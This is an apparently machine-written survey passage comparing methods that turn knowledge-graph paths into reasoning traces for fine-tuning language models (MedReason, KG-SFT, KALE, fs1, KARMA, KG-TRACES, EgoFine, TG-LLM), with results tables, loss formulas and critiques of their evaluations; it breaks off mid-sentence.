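Wu and colleagues compared their traces with about 20,000 that GPT-4o had written for HuatuoGPT-o1, an earlier medical model, without using a graph. They fine-tuned two general models on each set of traces. MedBullets is a set of clinical questions with four-option and five-option versions, and HLE is the medical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

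| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | Huatuo traces | MedReason traces | Mistral 7B, untrained | Huatuo traces | MedReason traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 48.2 | 59.9 | 58.7 |
| MedMCQA | 56.0 | 58.2 | 57.5 | 44.9 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 76.1 | 77.6 | 50.1 | 57.5 | 59.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 58.2 | 59.9 | 63.1 | 42.7 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
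| MedBullets, four options | 48.7 | 53.3 | 57.5 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 52.3 |
| MedBullets, five options | 42.5 | 49.7 | 52.3 | 33.4 | 46.1 | 47.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.2 | 17.3 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 14.4 | 16.6 |
| HLE, medical part | 13.6 | 14.6 | 16.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Average | 45.8 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 36.1 | 42.1 | 44.7 |

MedReason has the higher average for both students, but the Huatuo traces do better on MedQA for both, and on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA for Llama. The averages give each benchmark equal weight, although HLE has only about 100 medical test questions. MedReason's 9.7-point lead on HLE with Mistral is therefore a difference of about ten questions, yet it accounts for nearly half of MedReason's average lead for that student.

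Even a clear lead would not show that the graph caused it, because the MedReason set is also more than 50% larger, covers different questions, and includes 666 items from MedXpertQA and 57 from HLE, both of which are among the test benchmarks. The set also contains 6,475 questions from the HuatuoGPT-o1 data. Having GPT-4o write traces for those questions with and without paths would have isolated the graph's effect, but the study does not include this comparison.

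Wu and colleagues made the best model, MedReason-8B, by fine-tuning HuatuoGPT-o1 further on their own traces. The average over six benchmarks rose from 55.9% to 57.3%, although the MedQA score fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. The gain was larger for DeepSeek-Distill-8B, a general reasoning model, whose average on the hardest clinical tests rose from 25.5% to 33.3%.

Physicians from seven specialties also reviewed the training data, covering more than 25 randomly chosen questions per specialty. For each question, they compared two unlabelled traces, one from MedReason and one from HuatuoGPT-o1, and chose the one that was more accurate and easier to understand, or skipped the pair if neither was better. Physicians in all seven specialties chose MedReason's traces more often. Gastroenterologists chose them every time, and dermatologists and oncologists chose them more than 80% of the time.

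This is good evidence that doctors prefer the MedReason traces, but weaker evidence that the traces are correct. The physicians gave a single verdict on accuracy and clarity, so a trace could win by being better organised even if its facts were the same. Judging by the models trained on them, the two kinds of trace are also easy to tell apart without labels. MedReason's student model writes numbered lists under headings, while HuatuoGPT-o1 writes as if thinking aloud. A preference between two traces also doesn't show how many errors the preferred one contains.

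### What a matched comparison shows

Three other studies compare traces written with and without a graph for the same questions. *Knowledge Graph Finetuning Enhances Knowledge Manipulation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds written explanations to medical questions, a method called KG-SFT. *KALE* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes both the search for paths and the way the student learns from the traces. *Follow the Path* (Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas, 2025) uses general-knowledge questions. Its method, fs1, gives paths to large reasoning models and trains smaller models on what the large models write.

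The table shows each study's average accuracy across its tests, in percent. "No traces" means fine-tuning on answers alone, except in the last row, where it means no fine-tuning.

| Study | Student and tests | No traces | Traces without a graph | Traces with a graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, six medical examinations | 33.1 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, eight general tests | 60.8 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
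| Lv and colleagues | Mistral 7B, same tests | 55.2 | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, same tests | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B, six factual tests | 41.8 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

In the first four rows, traces written without a graph add five to eight points, and using the graph adds another three to four and a half. In the last row, neither kind of trace makes a real difference. Comparing graph-based traces only with bare answers therefore overstates the graph's benefit, because most of the gain comes from having written explanations.

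### KG-SFT: checking each sentence

KG-SFT finds UMLS entries in the question, the options and the answer, and gathers the triples around them. It keeps the 20 triples whose wording best matches the question, then adds paths between entities in the question, between the options, and from the question to the answer.

To choose among these, Chen and colleagues use HITS, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages. Each entity $e$ has a hub score $h(e)$ and an authority score $a(e)$:

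$$h(e) = \sum_{e \to e'} a(e'), \qquad a(e) = \sum_{e' \to e} h(e')$$

An entity scores well as a hub if it points to good authorities, and as an authority if good hubs point to it. The program gives entities in the question or answer higher starting scores, then updates all scores repeatedly. ChatGPT then writes an explanation from the ten highest-ranked groups of triples and paths.

The last step is a check that MedReason lacks. DeBERTa, a smaller language model, compares each sentence of the explanation with the triples and marks it for deletion if it contradicts them. If more than 30% of the sentences conflict with the graph, ChatGPT rewrites the explanation. This tests the steps themselves, but only for contradiction, so a sentence about something missing from the triples will pass. The check can also flag a sentence wrongly. In one printed example, the flagged sentence states that weight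 gain is related to appetite and is not a usual symptom of cancer, but the supposedly conflicting triple, (appetite, may cause, weight gain), agrees with it.

Even so, this check seems to account for much of the graph's benefit. Without it, the average falls from 41.8% to 39.7%, which is 1.2 points above the average from training on explanations written with no graph. Two of the six examinations have only about 200 and 250 questions, so a 1.2-point difference is little more than would be expected from chance. When Chen and colleagues trained on the raw triples instead of prose, the average was 38.9%.

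Those results come from 1,000 training questions per language, and the advantage over bare answers shrinks as the data grows. With 5% of the English MedQA training set, KG-SFT raised accuracy from 26.0% to 40.0%. With the full set, it raised accuracy from 47.8% to 49.3%. The largest gain, from 21.8% to 58.2% in Russian, is due more to a weak baseline than to KG-SFT, since the model had scored 51.2% on the same test before this training. Chen and colleagues also used a learning rate for bare answers that was one-fifth of the rate for explanations, which may have lowered the baseline's scores when data was scarce.

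The KG-SFT training data pairs each question with two instructions, one asking for only the answer and the other asking for reasons before the answer. The evaluation uses the answer-only instruction, so training on explanations improved the models' answers even when they wrote no reasoning steps.

### KALE: a faster search and a different loss

Lv and colleagues search Wikidata, where checking every route outward from the question is slow. For the 18,020 training examples of AbsR, a reasoning benchmark, such a search took more than a week. Their version of A*, a standard search algorithm, took less than four hours. It explores first the entities with the lowest value of

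$$f(e) = g(e) + h(e)$$

where $g(e)$ is the number of hops from the question entity to $e$, and $h(e)$ is an estimate of the number still to go. (This $h$ has nothing to do with the hub score in HITS.)

To make the estimate, the program picks ten random entities, called anchors, within three hops of the answer and measures distances from them. If $d$ is the distance in hops, $\alpha_i$ an anchor and $a$ the answer entity, then

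$$h(e) = \max_i\ \max\big(0,\ d(\alpha_i, a) - d(\alpha_i, e)\big)$$

Suppose an anchor is three hops from the answer and one hop from $e$. Then $e$ must be at least two hops from the answer, or the anchor would have a shorter route to the answer through $e$. Because the estimate never exceeds the true distance, the search still finds a shortest path. The estimate makes the search faster, but it doesn't make the path more likely to explain the answer.

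Matching is simpler than in MedReason. A keyword search finds candidate entries, and the program prefers those whose neighbours fit the context. For example, cider-making would suggest that "Apple" means the fruit, while the iPod would suggest the company. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they do not consistently measure or remove the remaining errors. GPT-4o then writes a trace from the question, the answer and the paths, and may use its own knowledge if the paths are irrelevant.

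The larger change is in the training. The student does not learn to copy the trace. Instead, a frozen copy of the model receives the question and the trace, the student receives only the question, and training brings the student's predictions closer to those of the frozen copy. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t})\ \|\ p_0(\cdot \mid q, r, y_{<t})\big)$$

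Here $q$ is the question, $r$ the trace, $y_{<t}$ the output so far, $p_\theta$ the student and $p_0$ the frozen copy. (The paper also includes the answer in the input in one definition, but not in another.) For the patient with diabetes, the frozen copy, given the trace, might assign option B a probability of 95%, and the student only 60%. With the other options grouped together, the divergence is about 0.56, and it falls to about 0.02 once the student reaches 90%.

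For Llama 3 8B, this loss mattered more than the graph did. The full method averaged 72.5%. Removing the graph paths lowered the average to 69.0%, while keeping the graph-based traces but using ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 66.3%. A rival method that trained the student on GPT-4o's reasoning without a graph averaged 69.1%, though Lv and colleagues report that method at its best setting. The choice of teacher also mattered, as the average was 66.1% when Llama 3 8B wrote its own traces from the paths.

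The benefit of paths also depended on the graph. Paths from DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia, gave an average of 69.5%, barely better than using no paths, and paths from ConceptNet gave 70.3%. The content of the traces still made a large difference. With deliberately irrelevant traces written by GPT-4o, the average dropped to 57.3%, slightly below the untrained model's average.

Lv and colleagues argue that their method, KALE, helps models use facts they already have. They asked each model whether a relevant fact was true, then looked at the questions it got wrong even though it had said yes. On AbsR, Llama 3 8B made such errors on 28.4% of questions after ordinary fine-tuning and on 4.2% after KALE. But the KALE model also affirmed the relevant fact more often, for 87% of questions compared with 63%. The training may therefore have taught it new facts, or made it more likely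 to say yes, as well as helping it apply what it knew.

The KALE paper repeats the KG-SFT experiment in medicine with Llama 2 7B. KALE averaged 43.5% over the six examinations, compared with 41.8% for KG-SFT. On English MedQA, KALE scored 45.9% and KG-SFT scored 41.7%. The paper does not test KALE without graph paths on these examinations, so the medical results do not separate the effect of the new loss from that of the graph.

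### fs1: paths as hints for reasoning models

For fs1, Zhang and colleagues used 3,519 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, a collection of questions that require several facts. Two large reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, answered each question once unaided and once with paths from Wikidata in the prompt. To find these paths, a program looks for one-hop paths between the question and the correct answer, adding one hop at a time only if it finds none. The paths normally contain the answer, but the prompt does not mark it.

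The paths raised the teachers' accuracy from 49% to 65%, as judged by a language model. After discarding traces with wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues had 3,886 traces written with paths and 3,434 written without, from the same pool of questions. They then fine-tuned eight models, with 360 million to 32 billion parameters, on each set.

With one answer per question, the graph-based traces beat the plain ones in only 15 of the 48 combinations of model and test, and six of those 15 were with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Averaged over all 48, accuracy was 28.0% with graph-based traces and 28.8% with plain ones. The largest student, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 42.4% without fine-tuning when asked to think step by step, slightly better than after fine-tuning on either set of traces.

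The headline result, an improvement of 6 to 14 points for the 32-billion-parameter model, uses a different measure, pass@16, and a different baseline, the model before fine-tuning. Pass@16 is the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. It is an upper limit, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because a user would still need some way to pick the right attempt. The measure also favours a model that varies its guesses.

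They found that the graph-trained model had its greatest advantage on questions that need three or more hops. They counted hops by the number of Wikidata relations listed for each question and assumed that questions with none listed needed more than three, so the hardest group includes questions whose hops were never counted. They also argue that the paths, and not a stronger teacher, explain the improvement, because students trained on traces from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 scored almost the same. But both teachers had the paths, so the result only shows that the choice between these two teachers made little difference.

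### Paths that connect without explaining

All these methods look for short connections, but a short connection is not always a reason. Suppose the graph that links diabetes to anaemia through kidney disease also records that both conditions cause fatigue. The two paths are equally long, but the one through kidney disease describes a mechanism, while the one through fatigue only shows a shared symptom. Fatigue is a hub, an entity with many links, so it would connect diabetes to hundreds of other diseases in just as few steps. If the graph also contains (diabetes, associated with, anaemia), the shortest path is that single link, which leaves out kidney disease.

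One of the training examples that Zhang and colleagues print has this fault. The question asks which geographic region contains the country that used the Ottoman lira, and the answer is the Near East. The path they supply goes through Konstantin Mikhailovich Bazili, who was born in Istanbul and worked in the Near East, but his career has no bearing on where the Ottoman Empire was. In the printed version, the second triple also assigns the "work location" to Istanbul instead of Bazili.

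Lv and colleagues report that about 98% of their AbsR paths reach the answer within three hops, and infer that the paths can explain the link between question and answer. But in a graph as large and well connected as Wikidata, three hops are enough to join many things that have little to do with each other, so reaching the answer, as the Bazili path does, doesn't show that a path explains it.

MedReason uses GPT-4o to choose the relevant paths, which works to the extent that GPT-4o already knows why the answer is right. KG-SFT ranks entities with HITS, which tends to favour well-connected ones. But when Chen and colleagues had Llama 2 70B score the entities instead, the average was 41.7%, against 41.8% with HITS. This may be because ChatGPT writes much the same explanation whichever triples it receives.

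Questions about exceptions pose a further problem. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question that asks which is not a typical symptom of cancer, persistent fever or weight gain. The answer is weight gain, but no chain of facts from cancer to weight gain could show why. The useful path leads to the wrong option, persistent fever, which cancer can cause by lowering the body's resistance. KG-SFT can find that path because it also looks up the options, but a search aimed only at the correct answer would miss it.

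### What the filter lets through

The trace about the Ottoman lira was kept because its final answer was correct. QwQ-32B generated the trace, which goes through several regions and then settles on the Near East, partly because the "clues" about Istanbul suggested that this was the intended answer. Training on this trace gives a student model an example of guessing what the questioner wants from clues it will not have at test time.

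MedReason's filter is weaker in one respect, because GPT-4o was given the answer before it wrote the trace. The trace ends by stating the answer, and the filter gives GPT-4o the whole trace along with the question. A trace containing only "The answer is B" would therefore pass. A confused trace would also pass if GPT-4o could answer the question unaided. The filter removes traces that reach the wrong answer or are too vague to yield one, but it does not test whether the steps support the conclusion.

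A stricter check would delete the conclusion and any earlier statement of the answer, then compare GPT-4o's accuracy with and without the remaining steps. Steps that made no difference would be suspect, at least on questions GPT-4o could not already answer.

Even the stricter test would not catch every false step. Wu and colleagues present an answer from MedReason-8B as an example of accurate reasoning. The patient in the question has type 2 diabetes. She feels full early in her meals and vomits food she ate hours before, which are signs that her stomach empties too slowly. Drugs such as semaglutide can make this worse. MedReason-8B correctly selects dapagliflozin, but it attributes the vomiting to high blood sugar and mentions cholesterol results that are not in the question. It also calls dapagliflozin a DPP-4 inhibitor, although the drug is an SGLT2 inhibitor, which lowers blood sugar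 through the kidneys. Finally, it describes semaglutide as blocking the receptor that the drug activates.

HuatuoGPT-o1's answer to the same question recognises the slow stomach and puts dapagliflozin in the right class, but wrongly recommends acarbose. A filter that checks only final answers would keep the earlier answer as training data and discard this one. A sentence-by-sentence check like the one in KG-SFT might have caught the misclassified drugs in the earlier answer, if the graph recorded their classes.

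## Should a template or a language model write the steps?

In most of the projects described so far, a language model turned the path into prose. A program can do this instead by inserting the names of entities into sentences that someone has written in advance for each relation. For the path from diabetes to anaemia, a template might produce:

> Diabetes mellitus predisposes to kidney disease. Kidney disease causes anaemia. Diabetes mellitus can therefore lead to anaemia.

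Given the same path, a language model might write:

> Years of high blood sugar scar the kidneys' filters. The damaged kidneys release less erythropoietin, so the bone marrow makes fewer red cells. This often happens earlier in people with diabetes than in other patients with kidney disease.

Each of the template's first two sentences restates one triple, so a program can check them against the graph. The second version explains why diabetes leads to anaemia, but it adds details about blood sugar, erythropoietin and timing that are in neither triple. Those details are true, but a program can't check them against the graph, and a grader model may accept false ones.

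The template's drawback is repetition. A path from high blood pressure through kidney disease to anaemia would give the same text with one name changed. After a few hundred such examples, the student can predict the fixed wording almost perfectly and has only the names left to learn from.

None of the projects below compares template-written steps with model-written steps on the same paths. The closest comparison is in KG-SFT, where ChatGPT's explanations worked better than the raw triples.

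### KARMA: several paths in one template

In *KARMA*, Choi, Jeong and Park (2026) used templates and tried to take advantage of the repetition. If several paths fill the same template, the texts differ only in a few names, and training can concentrate on those names.

Each path has to follow a schema, a fixed sequence of entity types and relations. One schema runs from a body part to a disease, then to a drug, a gene and a biological process. The program lists every schema that meets a few constraints, 522 in the biomedical graph. For each schema, it collects all the paths that join the same two endpoints. In the paper's example, the endpoints are the internal carotid artery, which supplies the brain, and a signalling process inside cells. Four of the paths pass through migraine and the gene HTR2A and differ only in the drug: ergotamine, cyproheptadine, methylergometrine or cyclobenzaprine.

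Since all four paths are in the graph, the program needs a rule for preferring one. It counts how many paths in the group contain each middle entity, then adds up the counts along each path:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{e \in p} \text{freq}(e)$$

Suppose a group has five paths with two middle entities each: A–X, A–Y, A–Z, B–X and C–W. A occurs three times and X twice, so A–X scores 5 and becomes the preferred example. The program picks the rejected examples from the lower-scoring paths and limits how many entities the selected paths may share.

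The four paths in the migraine group share the same disease and gene, so ergotamine must have ranked first because it lies on at least as many routes between the artery and the signalling process as the other drugs do. This is not evidence that it treats migraine better. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the top path is not necessarily correct. They asked GPT-4 to pick the most plausible path in 10,000 groups of four, and its choice matched the counting rule's 74.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, in 40.9% of the disagreements, GPT-4's explanation mentioned an entity from a path it had not chosen, so its choices are a rough guide.

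A template should add nothing to the triples, but this one adds a causal claim. Its first sentence describes the path as "a key hypothesis explaining the biological causality" between the endpoints, and the prompt includes a question about how a "cascade" gets from one to the other. The path goes from a disease to a drug that treats it and then to a gene linked with the drug, which is not a cascade. A language model might make this mistake in some of its traces, but a template repeats it in every example built from the schema.

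### Training on the names that differ

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, teaches a model to favour one whole text over another. KARMA's method compares only the names in the slots. For each entity name $e$, it calculates how much more likely the name has become during training:

$$r(e) = \ell_\theta(e) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(e)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the name's tokens, first under the student $\theta$ and then under the original model. For a path of $n$ hops and a group of $K$ candidates, the preference loss is

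$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{(n-1)(K-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \sum_{k=2}^{K} \left( r(e_j^{(1)}) - r(e_j^{(k)}) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2$$

where $e_j^{(1)}$ is the name in slot $j$ of the preferred path and $e_j^{(k)}$ is the name in the same slot of a rejected one. Choi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so the target gap between the two is 5. Before training, both values of $r$ are zero and each term equals 25. If training raises ergotamine by 1.5 and lowers cyproheptadine by 2.5, the gap becomes 4 and the term falls to 1. In the migraine slot, every candidate has the same name, so the gap stays at zero and the slot has no effect on this part of the loss.

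The full loss has two more parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{anchor}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{template}}$$

The anchor term rewards a high probability for the preferred names, because the gap could widen even as both names became less likely. The template term is the usual fine-tuning loss on the fixed wording. In chemistry, the preference loss alone raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 32.2%, and the full loss raised it to 34.3%.

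Choi and colleagues also found that tokens in the preferred names affected training 2.18 times as strongly as template tokens, whereas under DPO both kinds had the same effect.

### What KARMA gained in three fields

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a million examples in each field and tested it without the graph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Other data" means plain fine-tuning on existing training material. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and CSBench tests computer science.

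| Test | Untrained | Other data | KARMA text, plain fine-tuning | KARMA text, slot loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 36.2 | 43.4 | 27.3 | 54.1 |
| PubMedQA | 51.1 | 51.2 | 22.9 | 52.2 |
| MMLU, biomedical | 50.5 | 57.1 | 38.1 | 70.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 23.0 | 32.4 | 29.2 | 53.2 |
| GPQA, biology | 70.0 | 53.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| MMLU, computer science | 65.1 | 65.5 | 45.1 | 70.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, computer science | 19.5 | 24.3 | 18.0 | 25.6 |
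| CSBench | 34.5 | 50.6 | 37.2 | 49.5 |
| MMLU, chemistry | 50.0 | 49.5 | 37.3 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 14.8 | 17.8 | 12.6 | 19.5 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 16.1 | 17.2 | 17.2 | 20.4 |

Plain fine-tuning on the preferred texts lowered eight of the eleven scores. With the slot loss, the student beat the untrained model on ten. Template text can evidently make a model worse under the usual loss, and Choi and colleagues attribute this to the repetition of a few sentence patterns.

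Some of the scores are too low to be measuring knowledge alone. PubMedQA has three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%, but the student scored only 22.9% after plain fine-tuning, probably because it had stopped giving answers in a usable form. On the chemistry part of GPQA, which has four options per question, even the best model scored below chance. The models had only 512 tokens to reason and answer, so a student that learned to answer briefly could have scored higher without learning any science.

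The biomedical scores are also probably too high. Choi and colleagues tried 27 combinations of loss weights on MedQA, PubMedQA and the biology part of MMLU-Pro, kept the best one, and reported its scores on the same tests. The average scores ranged from 24.8% to 53.2%, and 13 of the 27 were below the untrained model's 36.8%. All the MedQA scores in this search are multiples of about 2.35 points, which suggests a sample of only about 40 questions.

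For computer science and chemistry, they kept the weights chosen in biomedicine, which avoids this problem. But the graphs for these two fields contain research papers joined by citations, and the 16 schemas are all the four-step combinations of "cites" and "is cited by". A path through the chemistry graph includes no step of chemical reasoning, yet the MMLU chemistry score rose by 13 points. The student may have learned which topics occur together, or just become better at giving an answer in the expected form.

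The comparisons between training methods are more informative because the methods share the same examples. On the six computer science and chemistry tests, the slot loss scored 0 to 2.2 points higher than a token-level version of DPO, though it also had more rejected examples. With equal numbers of candidates and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the slot loss averaged 33.9% in chemistry, against 29.5% for the token-level method and 27.1% without training.

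The counting rule also seems to matter. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with random selection, the biomedical average fell from 59.3% to 42.8%, below the untrained model's 46.2%. They had tuned the loss weights with the counting rule in place, which may explain part of the drop.

### KG-TRACES: marking the source of each step

When a language model writes the trace, readers need a way to tell which steps came from the graph. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind MedReason) had the teacher, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, label each step as taken from the graph or inferred by the model. The teacher also labelled whether each step helped to reach the answer. It was given the question, the correct answer and the possible paths, so this is again reverse generation.

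The student, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to predict a sequence of relations that leads to the answer, to predict the full triples, and to write the marked trace. At test time, the system normally follows the predicted relations through Freebase and gives the student the paths it finds, much as in *Reasoning on Graphs*. If no graph is available, the student can reason from triples it predicted itself.

The table shows the percentage of questions for which the first answer was correct.

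| Training | Paths at test time | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 45.7 | 20.2 |
| Answers only | None | 73.9 | 53.8 |
| All three tasks | None | 76.6 | 56.5 |
| All three tasks | Predicted by the student | 76.8 | 59.4 |
| No traces | From the graph | 83.9 | 62.3 |
| All three tasks | From the graph | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| All three tasks, no marks | From the graph | 88.1 | 68.1 |

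Training on the traces added about three points when the student had paths from the graph. Without paths, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on answers. Scores were one to two and a half points higher without the marks. When the student received both graph paths and its own predicted triples, the marks raised scores by 1.3 points on one benchmark and lowered them by 0.9 on the other.

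The full KG-TRACES system beat the published scores for *Reasoning on Graphs*, which were 85.7% and 62.6%. When Wu and colleagues rebuilt *Reasoning on Graphs* with the base model they used for KG-TRACES, it scored 80.3% and 50.7%. KG-TRACES beat this rebuilt version even without the traces, so the traces explain only part of its lead.

The method did not work well with medical graphs. The student model had no medical training, and a language model rated its replies to 714 patient questions on a scale from 0 to 1. The replies averaged 0.80 without paths, slightly above ChatGPT's 0.78, but 0.75 with paths from a medical graph. Wu and colleagues suggest that the paths were incomplete or did not lead to the answer.

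### Are the source marks right?

Wu and colleagues checked the student's source marks on 300 test questions whose traces contained both kinds of mark. They removed the marks and asked another language model whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

| Student's mark | Supported by the paths | Not supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,414 | 331 | 81.0% |
| Inferred | 212 | 602 | 26.0% |

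The student's marks agree with the judge on about 79% of claims. Marking every claim as coming from the graph would have agreed on 64%, so the student has learned something about the difference. But it marked 331 of the 933 claims without support, more than a third, as coming from the graph, so a doctor who checked only the "inferred" steps would miss them.

The sample also leaves out traces in which the student marked every step as coming from the graph, and these could have a different error rate. A language model made every judgement. The check did not cover the marks for whether a step was useful. It also did not test faithfulness, because a claim can appear in the supplied paths even if the student would have made it from memory without them.

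In a separate check of the training traces, people read 150 and found 86% of those for WebQuestionsSP and 83% of those for ComplexWebQuestions logically sound and factually correct. Wu and colleagues used all of the roughly 30,000 traces without filtering, and at these rates about 5,000 would be flawed. Three commercial language models also gave the traces average scores of 8.1 and 7.4 out of 10, but their prompt did not include the paths, so the scores don't show whether steps marked as coming from the graph really did.

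A program could assign many of the source marks more reliably than the teacher. If a template writes the steps, the program can record which triple produced each sentence. If the teacher writes them in free prose, the program could at least require it to cite a numbered triple, then check that the names in the sentence match those in the triple.

### Travel policies: when the path is the procedure

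Templates work better in fields where the graph itself contains the rules. *Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs*, from Expedia Group, uses a graph of cancellation policies that experts built by hand. One path starts with a complaint about poor service, narrows it to a faulty television, and then has the hotel offer an alternative. If the guest refuses, the path leads through compensation to a refund. Staff follow this path as a procedure, so restating it plainly leaves little out, whereas "causes" in a medical graph stands for a mechanism that someone still has to explain.

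The pipeline generates questions from templates and gives each one a trace that describes its path through the knowledge graph. A check rejects any trace that doesn't match a valid path exactly. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B on 2,764 questions, one on answers alone and the other on answers and traces. A question can have up to three correct options, and the model has to choose all of them and no others.

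| Questions | Untrained | Answers only | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 | 22.4% | 66.0% | 82.4% |
| One correct option (718) | 24.8% | 76.6% | 93.3% |
| Two correct options (163) | 12.9% | 20.9% | 35.0% |
| Three correct options (7) | 0% | 28.6% | 71.4% |

The traces added 16.4 points overall, but the model still failed most questions with two correct options. In 66 of its 106 errors on these questions, it chose both correct options and a wrong one, which the researchers call overconfidence. The training mix may have contributed, since 36% of training questions had three correct options, compared with less than 1% of test questions. Paths averaged 10.3 hops for wrong answers, compared with 2.2 for correct ones.

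The test questions come from the same graph as the training questions and draw on only 91 possible outcomes, so the result shows that the student learned this set of policies but doesn't show whether it could apply a new one. The answers-only version also wrote nothing before answering, so some of the 16.4 points may come from reasoning before answering, regardless of what the traces contained.

### Chemistry: a language model as the writer

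*One Hop Closer to Chemistry Superintelligence* uses chemical facts from ChEBI, an ontology (formal classification) of chemical entities and their properties, while KARMA uses a citation graph. The thesis lists all 158,036 paths of one to three hops in its filtered graph, whereas Dedhia and colleagues sampled random walks. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the questions and traces, and DeepSeek-V3 checks them.

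Running a template over the same paths would take almost no compute and would show how much of the students' gain on three-hop questions depends on Gemini's prose. ChEBI is little help in checking what Gemini adds, because it covers only a small fraction of chemical knowledge and gives no references to the scientific literature, as Langer, Neuhaus and Nürnberger note in *CEAR*.

### EgoFine: teaching that a link is missing

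*An ego network-based approach to fine-tune large language models using knowledge graphs* (Amelio, Buratti and colleagues, June 2026) presents EgoFine, a method that leaves out the reasoning trace. Its one question template names two entities and asks for the relation between them. EgoFine starts with the best-connected entities, gathers everything within two hops of each, and draws random four-hop paths inside these neighbourhoods.

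It also adds negative examples, because a model trained only on real links tends to find a relation between any two things. If two entities lie on the same path but have no direct link in the graph, the program can make "no relationship" the correct answer. It doesn't do this when every hop between them has the same relation, because a relation such as "is part of" may also hold between the two entities themselves.

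This rule conflicts with the purpose of multi-hop training. The path from diabetes through kidney disease to anaemia has two different relations, so if the graph has no direct link between diabetes and anaemia, EgoFine can teach the student that they are unrelated. A reasoning trace on the same path would teach that diabetes can lead to anaemia. Links are often missing only because nobody has recorded them.

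Amelio and colleagues report that removing the negative examples caused a drastic decline, but give no figures. Their main comparison tests only the choice of neighbourhoods, because the other version uses the same kind of negatives but draws its paths from the whole graph. With Minerva-350M, the smallest of their four models, the share of correct first guesses rose from 68% to 84% on PrimeKG and from 19% to 28% on WN18RR, a graph of word meanings. On YAGO3, a general graph built partly from Wikipedia, the share stayed at 42%.

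Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from PrimeKG rose from 55% to 72% for the smallest model and from 79% to 85% for the largest. Each question covers a single triple, so these gains show better recall of the graph but provide little evidence of better reasoning over several steps.

Amelio and colleagues also corrupted part of PrimeKG by changing relations at random and adding false links. The share of correct first guesses fell from 84% to 73% when 5% of triples were affected, and to 67% when 10% were. A template copies any triple it is given, true or false, whereas MedReason's prompt let GPT-4o ignore a path that seemed wrong.

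## How are time and causation turned into reasoning steps?

A path from diabetes to anaemia can be followed one triple at a time, but for questions about time and causation, the trace also has to include a comparison or a calculation, along with the facts that go into it. Whether one event lasted longer than another depends on the start and end dates of both, and no single triple contains the answer. Whether a treatment works can depend on who received it, and that fact is not on any path from the treatment to recovery.

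### Comparing dates and intervals

A temporal knowledge graph adds a date, or a start and an end, to each triple. Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, give an example with invented names that includes these two facts:

- (John Thompson, owned, Pearl Network, 1942–1967)
- (John Thompson, was married to, Sophia Parker, 1947–1953)

One of their questions is whether the ownership lasted longer than the marriage. The two facts share an entity, but reading one after the other doesn't settle the matter. A trace has to find the start and end of each event, subtract, and compare the results:

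> Thompson owned Pearl Network from 1942 to 1967, which is 25 years. Thompson was married to Sophia Parker from 1947 to 1953, which is 6 years. Since 25 is more than 6, the ownership lasted longer.

Another question about the same facts may need a different operation. To find how long Thompson was both married and the owner of the network, the trace would take the later start and the earlier end. If $s$ and $e$ are the start and end of each interval,

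$$\text{overlap} = \max\big(0,\ \min(e_1, e_2) - \max(s_1, s_2)\big) = 1953 - 1947 = 6$$

so the whole marriage fell within the period of ownership. *Looking for the Bottleneck in Fine-grained Temporal Relation Classification* (2026) presents a system that classifies pairs of events in a similar way. It first compares their endpoints and then combines the results into a relation between the intervals, such as one event taking place during the other.

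### TG-LLM: from a story to a timeline

Xiong and colleagues' system, TG-LLM, answers such questions about ordinary prose. It adds two sets of parameters to Llama 2 13B, one trained to turn a story into a timeline and the other to reason over that timeline.

The training data was built from small pieces of YAGO11k, a graph of dated facts, with the names replaced so that the model could not answer from memory. GPT-3.5 wrote a story from each piece. A program wrote the questions and answers directly from the graph, so the answers did not depend on GPT-3.5. The timeline lists starts and ends separately in date order, a format that worked better in trials. For a person called Thompson, it reads: ownership starts, 1942; marriage starts, 1947; marriage ends, 1953; ownership ends, 1967.

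The full system also puts the order of the dates and the gaps between them into the model's input. For the question above, the input could already contain the numbers 25 and 6, and the student would only have to choose the right gaps and compare them.

GPT-3.5 wrote several traces for each training question. Xiong and colleagues discarded those with wrong answers and sampled from the rest according to this score:

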